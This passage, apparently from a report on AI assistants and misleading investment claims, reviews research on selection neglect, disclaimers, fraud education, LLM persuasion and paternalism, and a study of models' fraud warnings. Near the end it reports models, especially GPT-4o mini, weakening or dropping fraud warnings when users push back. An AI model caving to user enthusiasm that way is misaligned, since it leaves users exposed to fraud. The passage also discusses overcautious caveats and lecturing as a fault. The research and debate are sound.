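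The advertisements came from *BusinessWeek* and *Fortune*. As Taha explains in *Selling the Outlier* (2015), Koehler and Mercer ranked each advertised stock fund against the other stock funds that the same company ran. The median advertised fund stood at the 79th percentile for one-year returns and at the 88th for both five-year and ten-year returns. Among only the company's funds with the same investment objective, the median ranks were the 80th, 100th and 100th percentiles. (A company may run only a few funds of each kind, which makes the top rank easier to reach.)

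SEC rules make it harder to cherry-pick dates, because an advertisement that quotes a stock fund's returns must give the averages for the last one, five and ten years. But the fund company doesn't have to mention its other funds. Advertising the winners also seems to attract money. Taha cites research in which investors put about 20 percent more money into funds with performance advertisements in *Barron's* or *Money* than into similar funds without them.

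### The other 28 funds

In the first of Koehler and Mercer's two experiments, novices and financial professionals saw an advertisement for two funds from an invented company. Both funds had beaten the S&P 500 by several percentage points a year. In one version, the company ran only those two funds. In another, it ran 30, and a third version left out the number of funds, as real advertisements do. Participants judged the company's quality and how willing they would be to invest in a new fund from it.

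People who did not see how many funds the company ran reacted as if it had only two. People who saw that these were 2 of 30 funds discounted the returns heavily. In one experiment, they were no more willing to invest in the new fund than people who had seen no past returns.

Ignoring the returns completely is reasonable. At the one-in-eight odds from the incubation example, luck alone would give nearly four of 30 unskilled funds three winning years in a row, so having two such funds to advertise does not show skill.

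The second experiment used two growth funds from a real company, Fidelity. Some participants also read a reminder that Fidelity ran 30 growth funds. Participants who didn't see the reminder were more confident that a new Fidelity growth fund would beat the S&P 500, and more willing to invest in it.

The reminder told participants almost nothing new. All but one agreed that Fidelity probably advertises funds with better-than-average records, and 77 percent volunteered that it advertises its best performers. Participants who hadn't read the reminder didn't give lower estimates of the number of Fidelity funds than those who had. They knew Fidelity chose which funds to advertise, but didn't think about the other 28 while judging the two in front of them.

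The reminder made no significant difference to willingness to invest among participants with below-median statistical reasoning. The typical user of an assistant is probably worse at statistics than a business student or a professional investor, so a number alone may help that user less than these experiments suggest.

### Why the missing results stay missing

Taha offers several explanations for selection neglect. The advertised results are vivid, while the omitted ones aren't on the page, so a reader must make an effort to imagine them. A reader who does imagine them still doesn't know how much to discount the advertised figure. People's estimates also tend to move toward a number they have seen, even when they know it is unreliable, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

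People make the same mistake with testimonials, like the profits that members post in the WhatsApp message. In an experiment for the Federal Trade Commission, people saw an advertisement for a business opportunity with testimonials from people who claimed to earn $2,200 to $2,600 a month. Of the viewers, 39 percent believed that someone starting the business could expect at least $2,000 a month.

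The same research tested a remedy in advertisements for a weight-loss program. When the testimonials came from people who had lost 24 to 36 pounds, 67 percent of viewers thought new users could expect to lose at least 20. Adding that the average user loses about 10 pounds cut that share to 46 percent. The disclosure helped, but nearly half of viewers still expected at least twice the stated average.

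Telling viewers only that the results were not typical left more of them misled. Depending on the product and wording, 23 to 51 percent still believed that at least half of new users would do about as well as the people in the testimonials.

Stating the size of the whole group can also backfire. Taha points out that consumers who learn that thousands of people have used a product may take this as proof that it works. A user might likewise be reassured that a WhatsApp group has 2,000 members, although a handful of winning screenshots would be easy to find in a group that large. The user needs to know how many members lost money, and no fraudster will supply that number.

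### The standard warning

Mutual fund advertisements that quote returns must carry a warning, usually that "past performance does not guarantee future results." In *Worthless Warnings?* (Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, 2010), participants saw an advertisement for an invented fund that had outperformed its peers. Those who saw the standard warning were as likely to invest as those who saw no warning, and had the same expectations for the fund.

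The warning fails even though most people notice it. In *Fooled by Success*, Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021) asked 167 people to choose between two invented funds with the same average return. One fund's returns had risen steadily over 4, 7 or 11 quarters, and the other's had no pattern. The longer the rising run, the more strongly people preferred that fund, whether or not the advertisement carried the warning. Of the people shown the warning, 81 percent later recognized it.

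Most participants also agreed with the warning. But when Johnson and colleagues asked what it meant, participants mostly took it to mean that past performance is a "helpful but uncertain" guide to the future. That is a fair reading of the words and isn't wrong, but the warning leaves out how uncertain the guide is, so readers can accept it and still rely heavily on the record.

*Persistence is futile* (Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton, 2021) tested whether people learn this from experience, in three experiments with 1,600 people. Each participant chose between two simulated index funds 60 times, once per simulated month, and earned money according to the results. Both funds followed the S&P 500 with some random variation, and the only lasting difference was that one charged higher fees, so the best strategy was to pick the cheaper fund every time.

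Participants kept chasing the previous months' returns through all 60 rounds. They learned little from feedback because the cheaper fund outperformed in only slightly more than half of the months. The standard warning didn't help most participants, and those with low financial literacy did worse with it than with no advice.

Experienced investors may think the warning about past performance is for other people. Weiss-Cohen suggests in Leeds University Business School's *Why do investors rely on past performance?* that they believe they can use past performance successfully because they know better.

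Green and Armstrong (2012) reviewed 18 experiments on disclaimers that governments require in advertising. The disclaimers increased confusion in all 18 and were useless or harmful in all 15 that measured people's perceptions, attitudes or decisions.

### Better wording

Mercer and colleagues also tried a blunter warning. They told people not to expect the fund's performance to continue, because funds that have beaten their peers generally don't keep doing so, and added that "strong past performance is often a matter of chance." The warning lowered expectations and willingness to invest by 12 to 23 percent, depending on the measure. By some measures, people ignored the past returns altogether.

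According to Financial Advisor's *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading* (2010), the participants were students, and the researchers conceded that the students probably read the advertisements more carefully than someone flipping through a magazine would. This limitation matters less for an assistant, since a user who asks about an offer is presumably paying attention to the answer.

Johnson and colleagues went further and told people that according to scientific research, "mutual funds cannot perform any better than luck." The message reduced the average likelihood of buying a fund from 6.6 to 5.7 on a nine-point scale. In a later study of 70 people, it eliminated the preference for the fund with the longer winning run. The average amount participants said they would put into that fund fell from $604 to $541 out of an imaginary $1,000, but the difference was not statistically significant. With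 only 35 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

But an honest assistant shouldn't use this wording, because it overstates the case. Low-cost funds beat expensive ones more often than luck would explain, and a few managers may be skilled. A user who knows this might also trust the warning less.

The message that worked in Weiss-Cohen and colleagues' experiments directed people to fees instead of past returns. As quoted in *Resisting the Lure of Past Performance*, it began "some people invest based on past performance" and went on to say that the best future results come from funds with low fees. Participants who saw it chose the cheaper fund more often and chased recent returns less.

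Newall and Parker (2019) devised this message in *Improved Mutual Fund Investment Choice Architecture*. Newall's explanation for its effect is social, that nobody wants to invest like "some people." But unlike the standard warning, the message also names a better way to choose, and the experiments can't separate the two effects. The second explanation seems at least as plausible, because the participants could see the fees throughout and needed only a reason to use them.

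### A three-minute lesson about fraud

A user who seems better at spotting fraud may only have become afraid of investing. *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial designed so that it could distinguish between the two.

Researchers randomly divided 1,976 American adults into three groups. One watched a three-minute video about the five sales tactics that FINRA teaches, such as promised riches and false scarcity. Another read the same information as text, and the third got no lesson. Everyone then judged two fraudulent pitches, adapted from real ones, and one legitimate pitch copied from a large brokerage firm. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest, and estimated the chances of various outcomes if they did.

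| Group | Interest in the frauds | Interest in the legitimate offer | Estimated chance of losing most or all money in the frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 5.41 | 5.14 | 12.8% |
| Text | 3.03 | 4.51 | 33.0% |
| Video | 3.21 | 4.80 | 32.0% |

Without a lesson, people found the frauds slightly more attractive than the legitimate offer. Both lessons reversed that order. Ratings of the frauds fell by more than two points, while ratings of the legitimate offer fell by only 0.63 points after the text lesson and 0.34 after the video. So the lessons mostly helped people tell frauds from the legitimate offer, though they also made people somewhat more suspicious in general. However, the trial used only one legitimate pitch at this stage, and a sound offer with a deadline or a free trial might have lost more of its appeal.

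The lesson wore off within six months for people who had seen it once, leaving them no better at spotting frauds than people who had never seen it. Half of those who got a lesson had also received a reminder after three months, in whichever format they hadn't seen before. At six months, those who got the reminder were still less interested in the frauds than the untaught group, and just as interested in the legitimate offers.

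The text had an unwelcome effect on people with lower financial literacy or lower cognitive ability. Six months after reading it, with no reminder, they rated their own chance of losing money in the frauds lower than similar people who had read nothing rated theirs. Burke and colleagues found no such pattern for the video.

The researchers call the trial a survey experiment in the 2022 journal version, which is accurate because nobody invested any money. Two of the four researchers worked for the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, which funded the work and has an interest in showing that such education works. But the team registered its hypotheses and design before collecting the data.

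The researchers also cite an experiment closer to real fraud, in which callers phoned past victims to warn them about particular scams. Two to four weeks later, the victims were more resistant to telemarketing pitches, especially for the scheme they had been warned about. An assistant has a further advantage over both kinds of teaching because it can warn users while they are looking at the offer, before they have had time to forget the warning.

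### Arguing with a language model

A video gives everyone the same lesson, while a language model can respond to a person's own reasons. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, tested whether this corrects financial misconceptions. (Lo is the economist who invented Capital Decimation Partners.)

In each of three experiments, participants rated their agreement with ten common misconceptions from −100 to 100, without knowing the statements were misconceptions. One was that actively managed funds tend to earn higher returns. Each participant then explained why they believed the statement they had rated highest, and rated it again at the end.

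In the first experiment, participants talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about this misconception and about a neutral opinion, such as whether cats make better pets than dogs. The model argued against both. Agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than agreement with the neutral opinion. Beliefs were still lower ten days later, but only 41 percent of eligible participants took part in the follow-up.

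The second experiment compared four activities. Ross and colleagues counted a belief as entrenched if the person's agreement rose by at least five points.

| What participants did | Change in belief, relative to the unrelated task | Share entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| Did an unrelated task | – | 10.8% |
| Wrote down their own reasons | No significant change | 19.6% |
| Discussed the belief with a neutral model | No significant change | 27.6% |
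| Talked to a model that argued against it | 49 points lower | 8.3% |

Beliefs started at about 56 on average on a 200-point scale, so a fall of 49 points left the typical participant close to neutral, unsure about the misconception but not convinced of its opposite.

The neutral discussion didn't change the average, but it entrenched more than a quarter of the participants, so others must have moved the opposite way. GPT-4o's inconsistency may be partly responsible. When Ross and colleagues repeatedly asked it to rate the misconceptions, it agreed with several of them on average, and its answers to the same question varied. They also suggest that discussing a belief with a conversation partner who doesn't object makes it seem more reasonable, though they didn't test this.

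Ross and colleagues conclude that a model corrects a user only if it intends to. Their experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the two models differed in more than whether they were told to persuade or stay neutral. The persuading model's prompt included finance professors' reasons why the belief was wrong, and the neutral model's didn't. The persuading model also held longer conversations. The professors' reasons might have produced much of the correction even without an instruction to persuade.

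An ordinary assistant also isn't instructed to stay neutral about a false belief. The 27.6 percent figure is therefore a warning about what can happen when an assistant politely explores a user's enthusiasm, but a poor estimate of how often it happens with current models.

The 49-point average effect seems somewhat too large because of who was excluded. Ross and colleagues excluded people who sent the persuading model fewer than three relevant messages, and after all exclusions they kept 76 percent of the persuasion group, compared with at least 95 percent of the other groups. People who stay in an argument may be more open to it. But even if none of the excluded people had changed their minds, the average effect would still be about 37 points.

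### Talking down to people

The third experiment varied how sophisticated the arguments were. Participants rated their own investing knowledge on a seven-level scale, and the model gave them arguments at their level, at least three levels above it, or at least three below. Matched arguments lowered belief in the misconception by about 54 points. Arguments below the person's level lowered it by about 29 points less, and participants found them less convincing and the model less competent.

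That difference is less certain than the 49 points because it depends heavily on who was kept in the analysis. Ross and colleagues kept only 44 percent of the people who got matched arguments, but 80 percent of those who got arguments below their level. On the extreme assumption that none of the excluded people changed their minds, the two averages would be about 24 and 21 points, and the gap would nearly disappear.

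The groups also differed from the start. Only people at least three levels above the bottom of the scale could receive arguments three levels below their own, so everyone in that group considered their knowledge average or better. In the first experiment, people who thought they knew more than average changed their minds less, even when the model had the same instructions.

The prompt for the simple arguments told the model to write for a middle schooler and never to use words such as "stocks" or "investment." The experiment therefore gives an assistant some reason not to explain what a stock is to a user who has just asked about volatility. Explaining a Sharpe ratio in plain English is a much milder simplification, so the experiment is no reason to avoid plain language.

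Arguments far above a person's level worked as well as matched ones, which is more troubling. They contained phrases like "Fama-French five-factor loadings," which people with average knowledge or less probably didn't understand. In the first experiment too, people changed their minds more when they found the model credible. Some of the persuasion may therefore have come from the model sounding like an expert. Fraudsters can also sound like experts, as the "professor" in the WhatsApp group does.

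### Giving the user something to apply

The standard warning and the phrase "results not typical" leave the reader to work out what is missing and how much it matters. The more successful messages gave people something specific to apply to the claim in front of them, whether that was the number of funds the company ran, the average user's weight loss, the importance of fees, or a list of tactics to look for in a pitch. GPT-4o went further and answered the reason the person had just given.

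The most useful correction to a selected record is usually the results that the seller left out. But hinting that such results exist may not be enough. Koehler and Mercer's participants with weaker statistical reasoning read that the company ran 30 funds and were still about as willing to invest. Mercer and colleagues' blunter warning stated the conclusion without mentioning selection, and it also worked. An assistant could combine the two approaches. For the newsletter message, it could mention the picks that the advertisement leaves out and add that the five winners are therefore very weak evidence about the next pick.

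Explaining corrections at the user's level makes sense, even though Ross and colleagues' evidence for it is shaky. Taha cites a study that asked three highly educated groups three simple questions about chance, such as what percentage equals 1 in 1,000. No more than 21 percent of any group got all three right. A user who accepts a correction because it sounds clever hasn't learned how to judge the next advertisement, and may accept the seller's clever reply just as readily.

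Apart from whether trying to change users' minds respects them, changing what they believe may not change what they buy. Ross and colleagues measured only what people said they believed, right after the conversation and, in the first experiment, again ten days later. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Koehler and Mercer, Johnson and colleagues, and Burke and colleagues asked about imaginary investments. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues paid participants according to their choices, but the participants weren't risking their savings.

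The misconceptions in Ross and colleagues' experiments were also general, such as the belief that stocks in better-run companies are always better buys. No participant had a financial or emotional stake in a particular offer. The user in the WhatsApp group, by contrast, may already have a rising balance on the screen and a "professor" ready to answer any doubt an assistant raises before midnight.

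## When does a warning become paternalism?

The WhatsApp user asked the assistant only for payment instructions. If the assistant warns the user against paying, it competes with the "professor" for the user's trust, and some people would call the warning paternalistic. Whether they are right depends on what the assistant does and why.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a standard definition in *Paternalism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One person acts paternalistically toward another by interfering with the other's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because the first person believes this will improve the other's welfare or otherwise promote their good. An act that doesn't meet all three conditions isn't paternalism, though it may be wrong for another reason.

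Interference is the hardest condition to define. Dworkin's clear cases are threatening force, lying, withholding information that someone has a right to, and imposing requirements. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider definition that also covers interfering with a person's decision-making. This suits an assistant better, since most of its power over users comes through what they read.

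### Which replies interfere

Stating a base rate doesn't interfere with the user's choice. The newsletter user asked whether the subscription was worth $300. The average abnormal return of such letters is near zero, which is part of the answer, and the user can still subscribe after hearing it.

Volunteering a doubt is closer to paternalism, because the app user asked only for a multiplication. But telling the user that the 2,700 percent comes from three weeks of results removes none of their options and gives them more information for the decision. Dworkin's original essay, also called *Paternalism*, starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that a person's own good never justifies compelling them. Mill did not object to arguing with people, and wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that concern for a man's own good gives others "good reasons for remonstrating with him, or reasoning with him". An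 unrequested doubt can still be condescending, which is a fair complaint about manners rather than paternalism.

A user who has already taken in a warning learns nothing from reading it again. If the assistant attaches the same paragraph to every later answer, it imposes a small requirement on the user, who has to get through that paragraph each time to receive help. A warning about something new, such as a withdrawal fee that the group has just demanded, isn't a repetition.

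Suppose instead that the assistant withholds the $56,000 figure because it might excite the user. Dworkin's definition leaves this case unclear. He describes a father who doubts a child's financial sense and so leaves the money to a sibling to use in the child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to find any interference. The app user likewise has no obvious right to a multiplication that any phone can do. But the assistant would still be controlling what the user gets to consider, so the wider definition covers it. Withholding the figure would also achieve little, because the user can find it in ten seconds and will then have it without the context.

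Refusing to explain how to send the crypto obstructs the user more than a warning does. If the assistant refuses purely to protect the user, that is paternalism. If it also refuses because the money would help thieves find new victims, the case is mixed, and Dworkin asks whether it is too strict to require that the user's welfare be the only motive. If a developer has its assistant answer every question about money with "consult a professional" mainly to avoid lawsuits, users may well call that paternalistic, but it doesn't meet Dworkin's definition because the developer isn't doing it for their sake.

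Steering by emphasis is the hardest to judge because an assistant can't avoid emphasizing something. Morningstar's figures show that 20 percent of active US stock funds succeeded over ten years and 80 percent failed, and these two ways of stating the same fact affect people differently. In Dworkin's example, people are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 percent of patients survive it than when told that 10 percent die. An assistant can give both halves of such a figure, but it starts to act paternalistically when it picks the half that will produce the decision it prefers. Dworkin suggests, as a limited test, that hidden influence reduces a person's autonomy if they would reject it on learning of it and it would then stop working.

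Exaggerating a warning is a much clearer case of paternalism. If an assistant tells the WhatsApp user that the police have confirmed the fraud, when fraud is only very probable, the assistant has lied to the user for the user's own good.

### Is the user choosing freely?

Paternalism isn't always wrong, and the main dispute is about when it is justified. Arneson's (1998) encyclopedia entry *Paternalism* defines soft paternalism as the view that paternalism can be justified only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary. Hard paternalists think it can be justified even when the choice was voluntary.

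Mill's example is a person about to cross a damaged bridge. In Dworkin's version, the person speaks only Japanese, so nobody can explain the danger. A soft paternalist would hold them back by force, but only long enough to find out whether they know about the bridge. If they do know and still want to cross, the soft paternalist has to let them, though a hard paternalist might still stop them.

Likewise, the WhatsApp user means to buy an investment, but the money will probably go to thieves. About three-quarters of the victims in the FBI's count didn't know anyone was deceiving them, so a soft paternalist could accept an assistant that withholds the payment steps until the user has heard about the likely fraud. Since the assistant and the user share a language, it can simply explain the danger.

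The difficult case is a user who hears the warning but doesn't believe it, perhaps because the "professor" said that banks and AI companies fear competition. This user is still acting on a false belief. But if disbelieving the warning always counted as failing to understand it, nobody could knowingly disagree with an assistant, and soft paternalism would permit everything that hard paternalism does.

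Joel Feinberg, the philosopher most associated with soft paternalism, partly answers this question in *Harm to Self* (1986). He argued that the riskier and less reversible an act is, the more clearly voluntary it should be before others let it go ahead. By that standard, a crypto transfer to a stranger tonight requires much better evidence that the user understands the decision than a subscription they can cancel. An assistant can reasonably keep declining to help with the transfer while the user's confidence rests only on something the group said.

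Misleading records fall in between. The Titan advertisement left readers with a false belief about a material fact, since no customer had earned the return, and correcting it easily meets the soft paternalist's test. The newsletter buyer may hold no false belief and may only be showing selection neglect. Feinberg's view, as Dworkin summarizes it, covers this case too. When a choice isn't fully voluntary, others may supply information or point out defects in the person's reasoning, but once the choice is voluntary they have to respect it. So an assistant may mention the missing picks, but it has no grounds to obstruct the purchase.

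It also matters whether the user is mistaken about facts or merely has unusual tastes. In Dworkin's terms, a weak paternalist would interfere only with means that defeat a person's own ends, while a strong paternalist would also override the ends. A user who subscribes to get rich may have chosen a poor means, but one who subscribes because they enjoy reading about companies has chosen a reasonable one and would be right to resent a lecture about index funds.

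### Protecting beliefs

A related kind of paternalism is meant to make people's beliefs more accurate. Alvin Goldman named it in *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991). In his main example, judges keep some relevant evidence from jurors, such as a defendant's past crimes, partly because jurors would give it too much weight. Goldman argued that such control over information can be justified if it leads people to more accurate conclusions.

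People give past returns too much weight, but an assistant that leaves them out and discusses only fees has less justification than a court that keeps evidence from a jury. Excluding evidence protects the defendant, whose fate the jury decides, whereas an investor decides about their own money. Jurors also know that rules of evidence exist, but a user who gets an answer without the returns may not realize that the assistant left anything out.

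Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defends a broader version in *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013). He counts a practice as epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with someone's freedom to inquire as they see fit, without their consent, to improve their beliefs. He argues mainly that overconfident people underestimate their own biases and won't volunteer for correction, so others sometimes have to impose it, for example by requiring doctors to use statistical models in diagnosis. He would allow this only if the evidence makes it very likely to improve the beliefs of the people affected, and if moral and other reasons don't count against it.

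Volunteering a base rate does well by this standard. It barely interferes with the user's inquiry, and users who reason badly about selection are the ones who won't ask for it. Hiding the returns does much worse, because it would deprive users of information about volatility and leave them without an answer when the next seller brings up the record.

### Steering or teaching

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the word "nudge", use it for any way of presenting choices that predictably changes people's behavior without forbidding an option or significantly changing the financial incentives. Automatic enrollment in a pension is the classic example. Employees can opt out, but few do, because people tend to leave things as they are. Thaler and Sunstein call their approach libertarian paternalism. Dworkin doubts that "paternalism" fits, since a warning label on a cigarette packet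 doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty.

Sunstein counts warnings and reminders as nudges, so by his definition almost everything a helpful assistant writes is a nudge. In *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff make a more useful distinction between nudges and boosts. A nudge changes what people do in a particular setting, often by working with biases they already have, while a boost builds a skill they can choose to use elsewhere. One sign that a boost has worked is that its effect continues after the intervention ends.

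An assistant that puts an index fund at the top of every list of options is nudging. If it explains that five winners out of 200 picks mean little, because anyone who sells many picks can point to five winners, it is attempting a boost. The user could later apply the same reasoning to a fund company or a YouTube tipster.

Boosts also have weaknesses. They need the user's attention, and the effect of the three-minute fraud lesson that Burke and colleagues tested wore off within six months without a reminder. For the WhatsApp message with its midnight deadline, a blunt warning is better than a statistics lesson, and the assistant can explain its reasons once the money is safe. A boost is more suitable for the newsletter user, who has time to learn.

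### When a warning isn't enough

In *Against Autonomy* (2012), Sarah Conly argues for going further than nudges, which in her view still leave people free to ruin their own plans. She defends coercive paternalism, including a ban on cigarettes, because she thinks people reliably choose badly even by their own standards. She would allow a measure only if it serves the person's own long-term goals, works, has benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and is the most efficient way to get those benefits.

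Fraud is a good case for her argument. Suppose that 100 people send the WhatsApp message and 95 of them are each about to lose $2,000 to fraud. If withholding the payment steps stopped only one victim in ten, it would save about $19,000. If the delay cost the other five users $100 each, the total cost would be $500. Protection may also serve autonomy, since someone who loses their savings has far fewer choices afterward.

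One reply is that Conly was writing about laws, which voters can debate and repeal. Voters have no such control over a company that trains an assistant, and the assistant sees only a few sentences about a user's life. Withholding the steps may also fail to meet her condition that the measure work, because the "professor" will supply them.

That reply is weakest for fraud, because an assistant can decline and warn at the same time, which should protect at least as many people as warning alone. But a soft paternalist can reach the same conclusion without Conly's more controversial premise. For the newsletter, Conly's own conditions imply that the assistant should help, because refusing to discuss subscribing would save the user at most a few hundred dollars and would probably frustrate some users who had good reasons to subscribe.

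### The case for the long shot

Now consider a user who has read everything about the three-week crypto strategy and still wants to put in $2,000.

If the strategy again has no edge and a volatility of 80 percent a year, then under the same standard model the chance of at least doubling the money within a year is about one in ten, and the chance of losing more than half is about one in three. Someone who could bear the loss, and for whom $4,000 would solve a problem that $2,000 can't, might reasonably accept those odds. Others might enjoy the gamble itself. Mill thought a person's own way of living is best "because it is his own mode", even if someone else could design a better one.

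Arneson describes two general arguments for leaving such people alone. Permitting paternalism may do more harm than good in the long run, and it may violate a right to autonomy whatever the results. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope lists others, including that people usually know their own interests best and that they develop by making choices. Someone who loses $200 on a bad tip at 25, for example, may learn to avoid larger losses later.

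These arguments are persuasive when the adult is informed, but much weaker otherwise. A user who thinks the chance of reaching $56,000 is one in ten, when it is below one in 100,000, hasn't accepted the real gamble. The case for liberty therefore also supports stating the odds clearly before leaving the decision to the user. It hardly applies to the WhatsApp group, where there is no chance of a payout because the platform's operators never intend to pay. And if the money belongs partly to a spouse, objecting on the spouse's behalf isn't paternalism.

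### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules about how far their models should defer to users. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its document, the Model Spec, around five values. A model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, support people's agency, and show care. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

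*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticizes models that follow instructions only literally or seek immediate approval. The passage also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse". The model may raise overlooked consequences, for example when a user is about to send an angry email, but it may not treat its forecast of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. In Mowshowitz's blunter reading, the AI should warn people when they are being idiots and then let them go ahead.

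According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, OpenAI keeps as many Model Spec rules as possible at the weakest of five levels, where context alone can override them, to give users latitude and avoid overprotecting them. OpenAI also tells the model not to turn requests for help into unwanted lectures.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI counts both placing the order without asking and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait. The same approach would suit someone who had asked an assistant to stop them from chasing hot stocks. Reminding that person isn't paternalism in Dworkin's sense, because they consented in advance.

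Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are too obvious to teach the model how to handle hard cases. One reason the lava cake case is easy is that the user knows what a cake is. The WhatsApp user doesn't know what they are about to buy, so asking whether they are sure would achieve little.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect choices it wouldn't make itself. If a legal activity endangers only the user, they want Claude to weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy and generally favor autonomy. They list needless caveats and "lecturing or moralizing when no one asked" among the faults of over-caution. They also want Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing and to volunteer relevant information by default.

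These instructions can conflict. The app user didn't ask about the three weeks, so mentioning them is both an unrequested caveat and relevant information. The choice depends largely on what counts as "needless", and a sensible test is whether the fact could change this user's decision. The three weeks could change it, but a reminder that crypto is volatile couldn't if the user has just mentioned that.

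OpenAI handles a similar conflict by making objectivity one of its stronger defaults. The model can argue for one side if a user asks, but Newsroom America reports that it shouldn't infer that wish from a guess about what the user wants to hear. A user's excitement about a fund is therefore no reason to judge the fund more favorably. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

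### Persuading in the open

In experiments by Ross and colleagues, a model that argued against a misconception corrected it far better than one that discussed it neutrally. So although neutrality seems more respectful, an assistant that cares about the user's beliefs has a reason to persuade deliberately, which can become manipulation.

Philosophers don't agree on what manipulation is, but Dworkin describes the common ground as influence that bypasses or subverts a person's capacity to reason. In ideal rational persuasion, the person sees reasons that support the choice and acts because of them. Someone can persuade this way while wanting to change the other person's mind. A user's feeling of being manipulated doesn't settle whether they were. Dworkin cites experiments in which people on the left and right accepted a nudge when it served their own politics and objected when it served the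 other side's. A user who loves a fund may likewise see manipulation in any criticism of it.

Whether an argument persuades people doesn't show whether it is paternalistic either, because they may give in to jargon they can't follow, without seeing any reason to change their minds.

Openness helps keep a warning from becoming paternalistic. Dworkin distinguishes several degrees of openness in nudges: a person may notice only the influence, may also know that someone arranged it on purpose and why, or may know how it works as well. An assistant can easily reach the last degree with the newsletter. It can state the base rate, admit that it thinks the advertisement gives too rosy an impression, and correct that impression by explaining that readers tend to forget the picks they can't see.

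Some effective messages would look much worse if the assistant had to explain why it worded them that way. For example, if an assistant opened its advice about fees with "some people invest based on past performance" to embarrass the user, it would have to admit that. It could give the advice about fees without that opening.

Persuasion might be less effective when people know about it. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well after people learned that someone had chosen it for its effect. That is mildly encouraging, but accepting a default is very different from giving up a belief about money, and Ross and colleagues didn't compare open persuasion with concealed persuasion.

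Askell and colleagues write that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. For a dubious investment, the assistant should disclose what it is arguing for, why, how sure it is, and what evidence would change its verdict. A user who knows this can argue back, or say that they have heard enough and just want the calculation.

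## How do current assistants respond to dubious investment offers?

We can only tell whether models follow their developers' rules by showing them investment offers. Powdthavee did this in spring 2026 with twelve products, ranging from an S&P 500 index fund to outright frauds.

The experiment tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 3. It tested each model on each product 40 times, for a total of 3,360 conversations. In half of them the user asked for an honest assessment, and in the other half said they were "already fairly keen". In every conversation, the user ended the opening message by asking whether the investment was legitimate, what the main risks or red flags were, and whether the model would recommend going ahead.

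GPT-4o also judged the replies. It recorded whether each one endorsed the investment and rated its warning from 0 to 5, where 3 meant a clear warning that named the risks and 5 meant an unambiguous warning of fraud.

By this count, no model endorsed a fraud in its first reply. Warnings about the frauds averaged 4.57 for neutral users and 4.64 for keen ones. Powdthavee had predicted that keen users would get weaker warnings. Theirs were slightly stronger, but the difference is too small to matter.

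Two of the six frauds had no single feature that gave them away, and most models warned somewhat less strongly about these. One of the two, modeled on Bernard Madoff's, reported returns of 12 percent a year for nine years without a losing year, even in 2008 and 2020. Gemini's warnings weakened the most. Gemini also gave the legal but risky products an average warning of 1.93, compared with 3.60 from Claude. Powdthavee suggests that Gemini relies more on recognizing familiar patterns of fraud than on working out whether the returns are plausible. That would be a serious weakness in checking performance claims, since a cherry-picked record may contain no familiar sign of fraud.

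### What pressure did to the warnings

In most conversations the user replied twice more. In the first reply, the user expressed more excitement, claimed to have done research, mentioned a friend's good returns, said talks with the company were well advanced, or cited someone in finance who approved. The results varied greatly by model but hardly at all by which of these the user said.

When users pushed back, GPT-4o mini's warnings about frauds fell by 2.33 points on average, from strong warnings to roughly moderate caution. In one conversation about the Madoff-like fund, the user claimed to have done more research, and GPT-4o mini dropped its warning and gave a checklist for investing. Llama's warnings fell by 0.79 points and GPT-4o's by 0.52, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger. Training a model to maintain its warnings would therefore help GPT-4o mini but not Gemini,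 whose weaker warnings came before any pushback.

Models rarely reversed themselves outright. They went from not endorsing a fraud to endorsing it in only 9 of 3,350 later replies (0.27 percent). But this figure understates how much the models weakened their warnings, because a model can abandon most of its warning without ever recommending the investment.

The wording of the user's final question affected the assistants' warnings. They were stronger when the user asked for a specific reason not to go ahead, and weaker when the user expressed strong feelings about the investment and asked what it would take to get the model's support. Powdthavee calls this analysis exploratory, but it suggests that asking an assistant for the best reason not to invest is an easy precaution.

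These models ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model when building a product. In a follow-up with four of the models, Powdthavee tried a prompt that told the model to be encouraging and match users' enthusiasm. Warnings about frauds became 0.24 points weaker for neutral users and 0.44 points for keen ones. Every reply still contained a warning, and warnings to keen users remained strong, averaging 4.30. However, the follow-up covered only the first reply, so it doesn't show how much GPT-4o mini would weaken its warnings if it had both an encouraging prompt and an insistent user, as it might in an app that earns money whenever its customers trade.

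### Were the models better than people?

Powdthavee also asked 1,201 American adults to play the adviser for one product each.

| Product | Models that endorsed it | People who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk funds | 44.1% | 78.3% |
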